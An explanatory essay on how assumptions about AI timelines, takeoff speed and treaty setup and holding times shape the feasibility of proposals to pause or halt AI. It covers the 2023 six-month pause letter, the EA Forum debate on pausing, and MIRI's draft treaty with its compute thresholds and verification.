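# How assumptions about speed and timing decide which proposals to halt or slow AI look feasible

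## What a proposal to halt AI assumes about time

Proposals to halt AI are plans to stop, slow or forbid the development of the most capable AI systems. Many would limit the computing power that companies may use to train a system, through national law or a treaty among the countries where the computers are located. Supporters fear that AI more capable than its makers could escape human control, give small groups access to weapons of mass destruction, or set off a war between great powers. Opponents reply that a halt would give up large benefits and that research would continue in countries that ignored it. The two sides also disagree, often without saying so, about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, how fast governments can act, and how long a restriction would last.

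Two people might agree that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive work, could end in catastrophe if it came before anyone knew how to control it. But one might expect it in two years and the other in twenty.

A treaty that takes three years to arrange would come too late for a reader who expects dangerous AI in two. She will back whatever can start this year, such as a government order to companies in its jurisdiction or inspectors who count chips in data centres. If even that looks too slow, she may give up on a halt and work on making the systems safer while companies build them. A reader who expects dangerous AI in twenty years would find a halt today premature. It would have to survive about eighteen years and several changes of government before the period he worries about, and everyone would go without the benefits of further development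 in the meantime. He would rather fund research, train inspectors and wait for better evidence. The two readers already agree on how dangerous AI is, so arguing with either of them about that will not change much.

Neither reader's date is unusual. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, argues for a global halt and still puts the arrival of AI capable of catastrophe somewhere in "the coming years or decades", a range that includes both dates.

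### Timelines and takeoff

The two readers differ in their timelines, the time they expect AI to take to reach a stated level of ability. The level needs to be stated because someone who expects AI to write most software in two years may expect superintelligence in fifteen.

Takeoff is the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI far beyond human experts, and it may last months or many years. A timeline for reaching the second kind of AI doesn't determine how long takeoff will last. Someone with a twenty-year timeline who expects a six-month takeoff expects nineteen and a half fairly quiet years and then almost no time to respond. If someone with a two-year timeline came to believe that AI would automate software engineering next month but that takeoff would last ten years, her timeline would grow to about ten years. Governments would then have a long stretch to watch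 powerful systems at work before overwhelming ones existed. A plan to wait for warning signs therefore relies mostly on a slow takeoff.

Progress in AI has three main sources, and the argument over takeoff is largely about the third.

Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform when a company trains or runs a model. More chips, better chips and longer training runs tend to produce more capable systems. Because chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain, governments may be able to count them, so many proposals rely on a compute threshold (a legal limit on the number of operations used to train one model). In a September 2023 talk at the AI company Anthropic, Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year.

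Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into ability. Better ones reach the same result with fewer operations. The Epoch figure that Davidson used was 0.4 orders of magnitude a year over the previous decade, or roughly 2.5 times. At that rate a model that needs a given amount of compute today needs about a sixteenth as much in three years, and a threshold that nobody has touched has become much looser. Improvements made after training, such as better prompting or giving a model tools, come on top. Davidson reported that a single one of these could be worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute within some domain, sometimes more than twentyfold. (These are rates from before 2024, useful here for showing the mechanism.)

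AI-assisted research is the use of AI to find further improvements to AI. In 2023, Davidson called its effect minor. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock wrote in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that engineers at some leading laboratories credit current models with a significant majority of the code behind the next ones. Better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

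Davidson illustrated the point with a toy example. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and those papers double the efficiency of its own software, so the same chips can now run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two researchers finish in two months, and progress speeds up even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows down. In general, progress slows if each doubling takes more than twice the effort of the one before, and speeds up if it takes less.

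If the same ratios continue, the doublings in the first case take 3, 2, 1⅓ months and so on, and the first five take a little under eight months in total. In the second case they take 3, 4, 5⅓ months and so on, and the first five take about twenty-nine months. The only difference between the two cases is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

Davidson's evidence only narrowly favoured accelerating progress. Epoch's study of image-recognition software found that the second doubling of efficiency had taken slightly less than twice the effort of the first. He warned that the data were very noisy and that image recognition may be weak evidence about more general systems. He also took seriously the objection that AI research depends on large experiments, which take weeks or months of computer time however many researchers are available. In its extreme form, this objection implies that the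 pace could at most double or triple. Davidson thought a tenfold speed-up in software progress was a real possibility, which would fit ten years of improvement into one. Anyone who proposes a halt has to assume a particular speed-up in this range or design a plan that works across most of it.

### Kinds of restriction

People use "pause" to mean quite different things. The usage in the table is a convention for telling them apart, and other writers define the terms differently.

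| Term | What it means | What it takes for granted about time |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Work above some limit stops until a fixed date | The work that the pause makes room for can finish by then |
| Slowdown | Progress continues at a lower rate | Extra time helps even though dangerous AI still arrives |
| Conditional pause | Work stops, or restarts, when a stated condition holds, such as a model passing a test for dangerous abilities | Someone will notice the condition early enough to act on it |
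| Indefinite halt | Work stops with no end date, until those in charge judge it safe to resume | Political support lasts as long as the problem does |
| Permanent ban | Work stops and nobody plans to restart it | The ban can outlast every later improvement in chips and algorithms |

The MIRI team instead sorts halts by length, into short-term pauses of months to years and long-term moratoriums of years or longer. The halt it favours is indefinite in the table's sense, because it would end only when researchers had justified confidence that they could continue without catastrophe. The team thinks that could take decades.

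### Two tests

Four lengths of time decide whether any of these restrictions can do its job. The window is the time left in which a given restriction could still be put in place and work. Setup time is what it takes to decide on the restriction, negotiate it and build the means to check it. Holding time is how long the restriction stays effective before someone breaks it, evades it or repeals it. The time needed is how long the work takes that the restriction is meant to make room for, usually research on how to control advanced AI. A proposal then has to pass two tests:

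1. Setup time must not exceed the window.
2. Holding time must be at least as long as the time needed.

This is a bookkeeping device, not a result from the literature. It predicts nothing, and all four inputs are guesses, but it shows which guess a proposal depends on. The window can be shorter than the timeline. If the relevant chips and methods have already spread to a hundred places by the year before dangerous AI arrives, it is too late for a treaty that depends on monitoring ten.

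If the window is two years and the restriction is a treaty between rival powers, each will want verification, meaning a way to check that the other is complying. A generous assumption is that negotiation takes one year. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the great majority of the verification methods they reviewed would need years of research and development before anyone could use them. They were more hopeful about a tamper-proof processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. They thought engineers could design and test it in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. That suggests allowing one to two years for building it.

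If work on the verification system starts only after the treaty is signed, setup takes two to three years. At two years the treaty just fits the window, and if setup takes any longer, it fails. If the system already exists when talks begin, setup takes one year and the treaty becomes feasible, with the same terms and the same distrust between the parties. With a five-year window, the treaty is feasible in either case.

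| Order of work | Setup time | Two-year window | Five-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate, then build verification | 2–3 years | Just fits, or up to a year late | 2–3 years to spare |
| Build verification, then negotiate | 1 year from the start of talks | 1 year to spare | 4 years to spare |

The spare time is how long governments can wait before they start negotiating. If they had five years and a finished verification system, they could spend four years gathering evidence about whether a treaty is necessary, but they would have to start negotiating today if they had only two years and no verification system.

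Building a checking system beforehand moves the building time earlier but doesn't remove it, so this option is closed to a government that has a two-year window and no system. That government could still negotiate and build at the same time, which would cut setup to between one and two years. Engineers could do much of the work before diplomats have written the rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that, whatever the exact rules, much of the task is to establish which models, data and code somebody used.

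Setup time also depends on how much checking the parties insist on. Scher and Thiergart thought that physical inspections of data centres could begin immediately if countries let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews also need little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work against a determined state. Chip-based checks could be more effective, but a cheat could probably get around them until the research is much further along. A two-year window therefore pushes negotiators towards intrusive, low-technology checks that governments dislike, while a five-year window leaves time for less intrusive ones. Talks could also take less than the assumed year after a scare. Baker and colleagues cite the aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis and of the September 11 attacks as evidence that rivals can cooperate deeply and fairly fast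 when a threat is large enough.

Building first has supporters who agree on little else. The MIRI team wants the technical, legal and institutional machinery for a global halt, which it calls an Off Switch, to be in place before anyone decides to use it. Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier AI would be bad policy and has no realistic chance in the near future. But they want governments to start hiring experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers now, because these things take years and the decisive period will probably have passed if work begins only when the risks are unmistakable. They want a capable regulator rather than a means of stopping everything, but their reasoning about setup time is the same as the MIRI team's.

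A treaty that comes into force in time may still not last long enough for the safety research to be finished. If it holds for three years and the research takes two, it has succeeded. If the research takes decades, as the MIRI team thinks it may, the treaty has only delayed the danger, which may still be worth something but is not what its supporters promised. The speed of AI progress also affects how long a treaty can work. As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective each year, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how growing compute shortens the time a country has to respond to a rival's secret advance. A permanent ban would have to hold indefinitely to succeed.

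Unlike the other proposals, a slowdown can lengthen the window for another measure. Halving the pace of progress turns a two-year window into a four-year one, which is enough for the treaty above even if nobody has built anything in advance. But the slowdown also takes time to set up, and that setup has to fit into the original two years.

### The Collingridge dilemma

If a five-year window leaves years to spare, waiting for evidence looks like the sensible course. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of what can go wrong with waiting in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, he argued, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it, but these two conditions tend to hold at different times. Early on, control is easy but nobody knows enough about the harms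 to justify it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but impossible to foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the problems were obvious, but other technologies had grown up around the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would help much. He advised people to keep their options open and to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. Having the means to halt AI without yet using them is close to what he recommended.

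Croy objected to this advice. Keeping options open costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires an estimate of how bad the mistakes will be, which is exactly the kind of forecast that Collingridge said nobody could make. The objection also applies to AI. If the twenty-year reader is right, a verification system would stand idle for twenty years and be a poor use of money. Winter and Bullock reply that the stakes are so large that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, even on measures with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, but this reply also relies on a forecast about the stakes. Croy's own answer was that foresight comes in degrees. This seems right for AI, where many people have already described the feared harms in detail and the disagreement is over how likely they are and how soon they could come.

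The historical record is also more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, surveys some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension between knowledge and control real but far from absolute. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards. Civil aviation and nuclear power have good safety records because engineers built precaution into the equipment and the routines. However, the article counts regulation that lags and then catches up as a success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. It also lists risks from broad, loosely defined technological capabilities among the kinds that societies have handled badly, and that phrase fairly describes general-purpose AI.

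Catching up with AI also requires that AI not pull further ahead. People are bad at judging how fast things will grow. Winter and Bullock recall that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu, and that the International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that the growth of solar power would level off. AI's growth may also accelerate if AI-assisted research works as Davidson feared.

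Suppose a government believes it has a five-year window to halt AI, judging by today's pace. It watches for one year, then starts setting up a treaty and its verification system, which will take three years and finish a year before the window closes. At the end of year two, AI-assisted research doubles the pace. The remaining three years of progress now take eighteen months, so the window closes halfway through year four and the treaty arrives six months late. Even the modest acceleration that sceptics of a fast takeoff accept is therefore enough to make the treaty late. If the government had waited for the acceleration before starting, it would have had eighteen months for a three-year job. If the verification system had already been in place, there would still have been time for one year of talks. With a tenfold speed-up, less than four months would remain, which is too short even for the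 talks.

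## The six-month pause letter of 2023

The first proposal to halt AI that reached a wide public allowed almost no time for preparation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, made it in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The pause was to include every key developer and be "public and verifiable", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange it quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories a week later, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by early May there were 27,565.

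Laboratories and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers create AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and settle who pays when AI causes harm. Developers could still work on systems no more powerful than GPT-4 and sell existing products.

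### What the letter took for granted

The letter assumed that the companies could start a pause almost immediately. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that very few organisations could train the models the letter covered, and that the institute believed these organisations would welcome a pause but feared losing ground if they stopped alone. The institute's precedent was recombinant DNA research, in which scientists halted risky experiments in the 1970s and agreed on rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference.

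A verifiable pause needs a definition of what is paused and someone to check compliance, and the letter provided neither. It covered systems more powerful than GPT-4, but nobody can tell whether a model meets that description before training it. The Future of Life Institute suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of compute, but didn't name a figure. The fallback, a government moratorium, would have been even slower because a government would have needed legal authority, a threshold and inspectors. If arranging these had taken six months, the moratorium would have begun on the day the pause was due to end.

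The letter's easiest assumption was that a pause could hold for six months. If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the rate Davidson cited, a fixed compute threshold would allow only about 1.6 times as much effective compute after six months. The institute also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

The institute conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". By its own account, then, the six-month minimum left time only for the narrower job of getting rival companies to agree on safety protocols. It hoped that the call for a pause would also build political will for the rest, and pointed out that UNESCO was already using the letter to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics. That may be a good reason to write a letter, but the letter would have had much the same political effect whether or not anyone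 paused.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause was better than nothing. But AI had taken more than sixty years to get from first proposals to its 2023 abilities, he argued, and making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. That is at least thirty years, or sixty times the length of the proposed pause. He expected the work to be slow because engineers usually learn from failures, and he thought a failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

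He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. The countries behind it would shut down the large computing clusters, track every graphics processor sold and set a ceiling on training compute. They would have to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre in a country outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war. (Two days later he clarified that he meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk came from possible retaliation.)

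Yudkowsky saw that a fixed ceiling would not last thirty years, so he proposed lowering it as training methods improved. If they kept improving at Davidson's rate, the ceiling would have to fall to roughly a ten-thousandth of its starting level within a decade. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), an overview of the arguments about pausing, says that once people can train dangerous AI on a laptop, governments must restrict laptops or give up. Alexander thought a total stop might delay AI by a few decades. When he tried severely restricting the world's computing power in an online forecasting calculator, the latest date he could get for transformative AI was 2070, compared with 2040 originally. Even a stop that went about as well as he could imagine would therefore only just cover the thirty years in Yudkowsky's lower estimate of the research time.

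The reply thus fixes the letter's holding time but greatly lengthens its setup time. A handful of companies can, at least in principle, agree within a week to stop, but an alliance prepared to bomb data centres can't form that fast. Yudkowsky pointed out that the alliance would not need every country to join, but he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. In its later treaty proposals, MIRI tries to work out how to put such a halt in place.

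### Pausing now or saving the pause

In September 2023 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held a debate about pausing AI. According to Alexander, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and several had signed the letter, yet the organisers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. Most people he had in mind believed that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case a pause of that length might stop nothing.

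David Manheim, a policy researcher who favoured an eventual international moratorium, argued that no concrete pause was ready to support because there were no clear criteria, no agreement from the necessary governments and companies, and no way to monitor or enforce one. In the discussion under Nora Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), he described a pause as a stopgap on the way to stronger international regulation. He wanted governments to start monitoring compute, apply existing laws to AI and commit themselves to an international regime. He also suggested that every country immediately pass a law banning models larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international body had reviewed them. That start date allowed well over a year for setup, whereas the letter had allowed no time.

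Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap does not ensure that a permanent arrangement will follow. Without an international regime, a few countries would pause while the rest did not, and she expected the researchers who cared least about safety to move to the countries that had not paused. She also opposed an effective global pause, because she thought enforcing it would require a government that could become a permanent tyranny. Manheim had in mind a conventional treaty with inspections, and thought that even treaties that fall short usually do some good. They disagreed about how long the international regime would take to set up partly because they had different regimes in mind.

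A separate group wanted to save the pause for later, a plan Alexander calls a surgical pause. Researchers learn more about controlling AI when they have advanced models to experiment on, so a month of safety research just before dangerous AI arrives should be worth more than a month today. In support, Belrose noted that before GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general AI system to study, and she judged that their theoretical work had achieved little and sometimes misled them. One commenter answered that the failure of the older methods doesn't show that the newer ones will work on systems smarter than their makers. That objection seems correct and weakens the case for the newer methods, but it gives little reason to expect good results from six months with GPT-4.

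The surgical pause also has to fit inside the catch-up time, the time a trailing country would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for just under two years. If the West had already stopped alone for six months in 2023 and China had used the time to narrow the gap by that much, only eighteen months would remain for the later pause. If everybody had stopped, as the letter asked, the gap would still be two years. The charge that an early pause is wasted therefore depends heavily on who takes part.

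The plan requires the leader to know when dangerous AI is close and how far behind its rivals are. Alexander admits that the leader may know neither, and the plan's supporters suggest allowing a wide margin for error on both. Yudkowsky had already argued in TIME that the critical thresholds may not be obvious and that a lab could cross one without noticing. If he is right, anyone who waits for a clear signal will act too late.

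Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture and had signed the letter, made a related complaint in a post with a co-author who goes by Gabe. They believed that all progress towards human-level AI should already have stopped. Many people in AI safety had told them privately that a stop would be ideal but was infeasible, so they argued publicly for something milder. Politicians then heard that hardly any experts wanted a stop, which kept it infeasible. The post calls this lying, and several commenters objected. One compared it to wanting a minimum wage of $20 and campaigning for $15, which nobody would call dishonest. Another doubted that most of the silent experts secretly agreed. Even if both objections are right, political support takes time to build, and that work will start late if everyone waits for a halt to become realistic before asking for it.

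The leading laboratory could start a surgical pause on its own at very short notice, but the pause could last only as long as its lead. Alexander did not think such a pause needed cooperation between governments or even between companies, though he said cooperation would allow more time.

Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried that a six-month pause might last for decades. He pointed to moratoriums that were meant to be temporary and became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests.

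### Overhang

The most common technical objection to a temporary pause is that unused chips or ideas, called an overhang, will build up during it, and the delayed progress will arrive all at once when it ends.

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every six months, and companies always train their largest model on all of it. (For simplicity, training takes no time.) A government freezes the size of the largest model for a year but lets chip production continue.

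| Months after the freeze begins | Chips in the world | Compute in the largest model, no freeze | Compute in the largest model, one-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 1, then 4 at restart |
| 18 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Six months into a year-long freeze there are twice as many chips, and by the end there are four times as many, but nobody has trained a larger model. When the freeze ends, companies can jump straight to a model trained with four times the compute. Without the freeze, they would have trained one with twice the compute first and had six months to find its faults. Algorithms may also improve during the freeze. At Davidson's rate of 2.5-fold a year, the jump would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. On these assumptions, the letter's six-month pause would have left a smaller overhang, about twofold from chips alone and threefold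 with algorithms included.

Even in this worst case, the frozen world never gets ahead of the unfrozen one. It catches up at month 12, after a year in which its most powerful model was weaker than it would otherwise have been. But it loses the chance to study the model in between. If dangerous abilities emerge gradually over several fourfold steps, that loss is tolerable, because researchers will still see them coming. If they emerge within one step, the missing model might have been the last one to show warning signs. Someone who expects a fast takeoff therefore has more reason both to worry about overhang and to want the extra year.

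One reply is to stop chip production too. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described a pause that would also stop companies from building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs and from developing algorithms that could contribute significantly to more capable AI. In the example, stopping chip production on the first day would keep the stock at 1. If production only slowed, so that the stock doubled once during the year, the jump at restart would be twofold. These added restrictions make the pause much larger, since it would cover chipmakers and researchers as well as a few laboratories. Preparing a six-month pause on that scale could easily take longer than the pause itself. The restrictions make more sense for the kind of pause Karnofsky had in mind, which might last decades, with small advances between one stop and the next.

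Manheim agreed that stopping temporarily and then removing all limits would make a fast takeoff more likely, but said that nobody was proposing this. A regulator could let companies go from 1 to 2 at month 12, and make them wait until month 18 before going to 4. They would then build every intermediate model, each six months later than without the freeze. Belrose doubted that this was politically realistic, because pressure to lift the pause quickly would grow as countries outside it began to catch up. Another participant suggested that progress might catch up only gradually, and only in part. A pause would then still delay powerful AI, but it would shorten the critical period just before powerful AI arrives, which the surgical pause is meant to lengthen.

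The time gained is worth the jump if people use it to write tests, train inspectors and agree on rules. After a year of that work, governments would be better prepared for the model at 4, even though nobody had seen the model at 2. They would be worse off than with no pause if everyone just waited.

### The six months that followed

By 22 September 2023, six months after the letter's date, no leading company had announced the pause and no government had imposed one. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be "for some time". That fits the view that a six-month pause would have stopped little, although he was speaking only for OpenAI.

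Some of the activity the letter wanted to see during the pause did take place. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, and a California legislator introduced a bill of intent about "responsible scaling". Some companies and researchers promoted policies of the same name, in which a developer says in advance which model abilities would make it pause development until it had better safeguards. This is a conditional pause, close to what the surgical camp had asked for. Leahy and Gabe thought such policies mostly served to make continued development look acceptable.

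The outcome is strong evidence against the letter's assumption that a pause could be set up quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the few companies involved did not stop immediately, and no government stepped in quickly when they carried on. The outcome is also evidence against the belief that the companies would welcome a joint pause, though no company had a guarantee that the others would stop, and they might have acted differently with one. It is harder to say whether the letter built political will, because governments became more active but GPT-4 itself had given them a reason to.

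No catastrophe followed within six months. Neither the letter nor Yudkowsky had predicted one by then, so this is only weak evidence against their view of the danger. It does suggest that a pause in 2023 would have been early by the surgical camp's standards. Because nobody paused, it is still unknown whether six months was enough to write good safety protocols, whether rivals would have used the time to catch up, and how large an overhang would have built up.

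## MIRI's proposals to halt now or keep the means to halt later

The 2023 letter asked companies not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4, but it didn't put a number on that limit or say who would check compliance. In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty that does both, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI. People could keep using existing systems. As in the MIRI team's research agenda from earlier that year, the halt would have no end date.

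One of the four, Peter Barnett, followed it in 2026 with a paper on a narrower problem. Governments that see no reason for a halt today may want one later, and he asks what could make it impossible by then. Someone who thinks the chance to halt will soon be gone has reason to back the treaty, while anyone unsure how long it will last may prefer Barnett's advice, which is only to preserve the ability to halt.

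### The draft agreement

Under the treaty, anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² arithmetic operations without reporting it. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. Larger runs would be illegal. Scher and colleagues would rather base the limit on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute instead.

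The treaty's ceiling is low enough to forbid companies from repeating training runs they have already done. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about thirty models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, the first of them GPT-4. Developers have put many of those models online for anyone to download, so no treaty could stop people from using them. This one would, however, cap any further training of existing models at 10²³ operations.

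Inspectors can enforce these limits only on chips they know about. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips and bring it into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few private individuals own that many. The 16-chip threshold fits the training limits, because a cluster that size would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours.

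The 120 days look optimistic. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 chips, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. The schedule in their appendix has authorities registering clusters of 100 chips by day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year. They also think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If inspectors missed a hundred of those and somebody wired them together, the chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about four months.

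New chips are easier to track than existing ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors could watch the factories and track each chip until somebody installs it in a declared facility.

They would then have to check what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues expect that developing tamper-resistant devices for this would take two to five years, and fitting them to existing chips would take one or two more. The treaty could start without the devices, but until they are ready, inspectors would stay on site and any chips they could not check would have to be switched off. This shortens the setup time considerably but makes the first years of the treaty the most intrusive and expensive.

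The United States and China would form the treaty's governing council, which could act only if both agreed. Scher and colleagues keep the membership small so that the rules can change quickly. For example, the head of the technical staff could tighten a threshold immediately, and the council would have thirty days to confirm the change. Other countries could join to get access to chips, and those that refused might face sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a facility where people were trying to build superintelligence, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023.

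The authors insist on worldwide enforcement because they expect developers outside a partial halt to catch up too quickly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would reach the US level in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up with both countries in a couple of years. Both delays are far shorter than the decades they think the research may need.

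### Why now, and why for decades

Scher and colleagues argue against delaying the halt until AI is closer to being dangerous, which supporters of a surgical pause would prefer. They say nobody knows how to tell when that is. Waiting would also give chips time to spread and governments time to build large secret data centres, which the authors think probably don't exist yet. Above all, they want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

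The surgical camp wants researchers to have the most advanced models possible to study when the pause begins. MIRI thinks those models would make the pause much harder to enforce, since an AI that can do AI research could find ways around limits on hardware. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing systems were not obviously capable enough to do this. But Winter and Bullock reported that engineers at some laboratories were already crediting AI with most of their code by April 2026, so that judgement may not hold for long. Once it fails, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary use of models, which is far more invasive than checking for large training runs.

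The case for a halt lasting decades rests on uncertainty about alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might be too short. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, they say, governments would want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They also doubt that companies could speed up alignment work by handing it to AI. Early systems may be too weak or too untrustworthy to do it, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build.

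They advise preparing for a long halt and ending it early if the research goes well. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of success in alignment research and an established consensus that the methods work. But an early end may not be simple under the draft's rules, because the council acts by consensus, and either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place by refusing to agree that the conditions hold.

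A country that lost patience could leave on twelve months' notice, after giving up or disabling its large AI clusters, but it might not meet those conditions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union also had no end date, and it lasted 32 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019. That would be just enough time for the research by Yudkowsky's lower estimate.

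### How long a compute threshold lasts

Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warn that later advances in AI could weaken it.

Suppose that a dangerous model needs M times as much compute today as the threshold allows, and that better methods divide the compute it needs by g every year. After one year it needs M/g times the threshold, after two years M/g², and after t years M/gᵗ. The threshold stops working when this ratio falls to 1, because a legal training run can then produce a dangerous model. That happens when gᵗ = M, or

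t = ln(M) / ln(g)

With the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, M = 1,000 means a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations today. Nobody knows the real value of M, and the rate g is almost as uncertain. The standard estimate of g, from data for 2012 to 2023, is about 3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it between 16 and 60 for models released from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, with the warning that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. The table uses 3, 6 and 60.

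| M, how far a dangerous model is above the threshold today | Lifetime at g = 3 | Lifetime at g = 6 | Lifetime at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 12.6 years | 7.7 years | 3.4 years |

Someone who expects dangerous AI in twenty years would probably choose a larger M than someone who expects it in two. But even a very large M does not add much time. Raising M from a thousand to a million only doubles the lifetime, and no entry in the table comes close to thirty years.

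The threshold also starts to weaken before the treaty comes into force. If M is 1,000 today and negotiations take three years, then at g = 3 the margin has shrunk to about 37 by signing, which leaves 3.3 years. At g = 6 less than a year remains, and at g = 60 the threshold has already been useless for more than a year. Negotiators could set a lower ceiling when they sign, and the technical staff could keep lowering it afterwards.

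Lowering the ceiling works only as long as inspectors can find the chips. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²⁴ operations in two years, and the treaty leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. Scher and colleagues point out that the size of cluster inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate as the compute a dangerous model needs. At g = 3, a limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, less than one after three and a fifth of one after four. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by the fourth year inspectors would have to monitor people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

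The remaining option is to lower g. To preserve a thousandfold margin for thirty years, governments would have to hold g to about 1.26, so that the compute needed for a dangerous model fell by only a fifth each year, rather than by two-thirds as it does at g = 3. Even a ten-year halt would require g to stay at or below 2. This is why MIRI's treaty restricts research as well as training. Restricting research is necessary for a halt meant to last decades, though probably not for one that lasts only six months.

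### Restricting research

The treaty would cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to spread training across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips and how to manufacture them. Officials would allow some of this work under supervision and forbid the rest. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the forbidden research. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling or medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted, as long as it did not advance general abilities.

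Officials would check compliance by interviewing AI researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the group is small. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. But the wider group is much bigger. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ around a million, most of them in jobs that have little to do with research.

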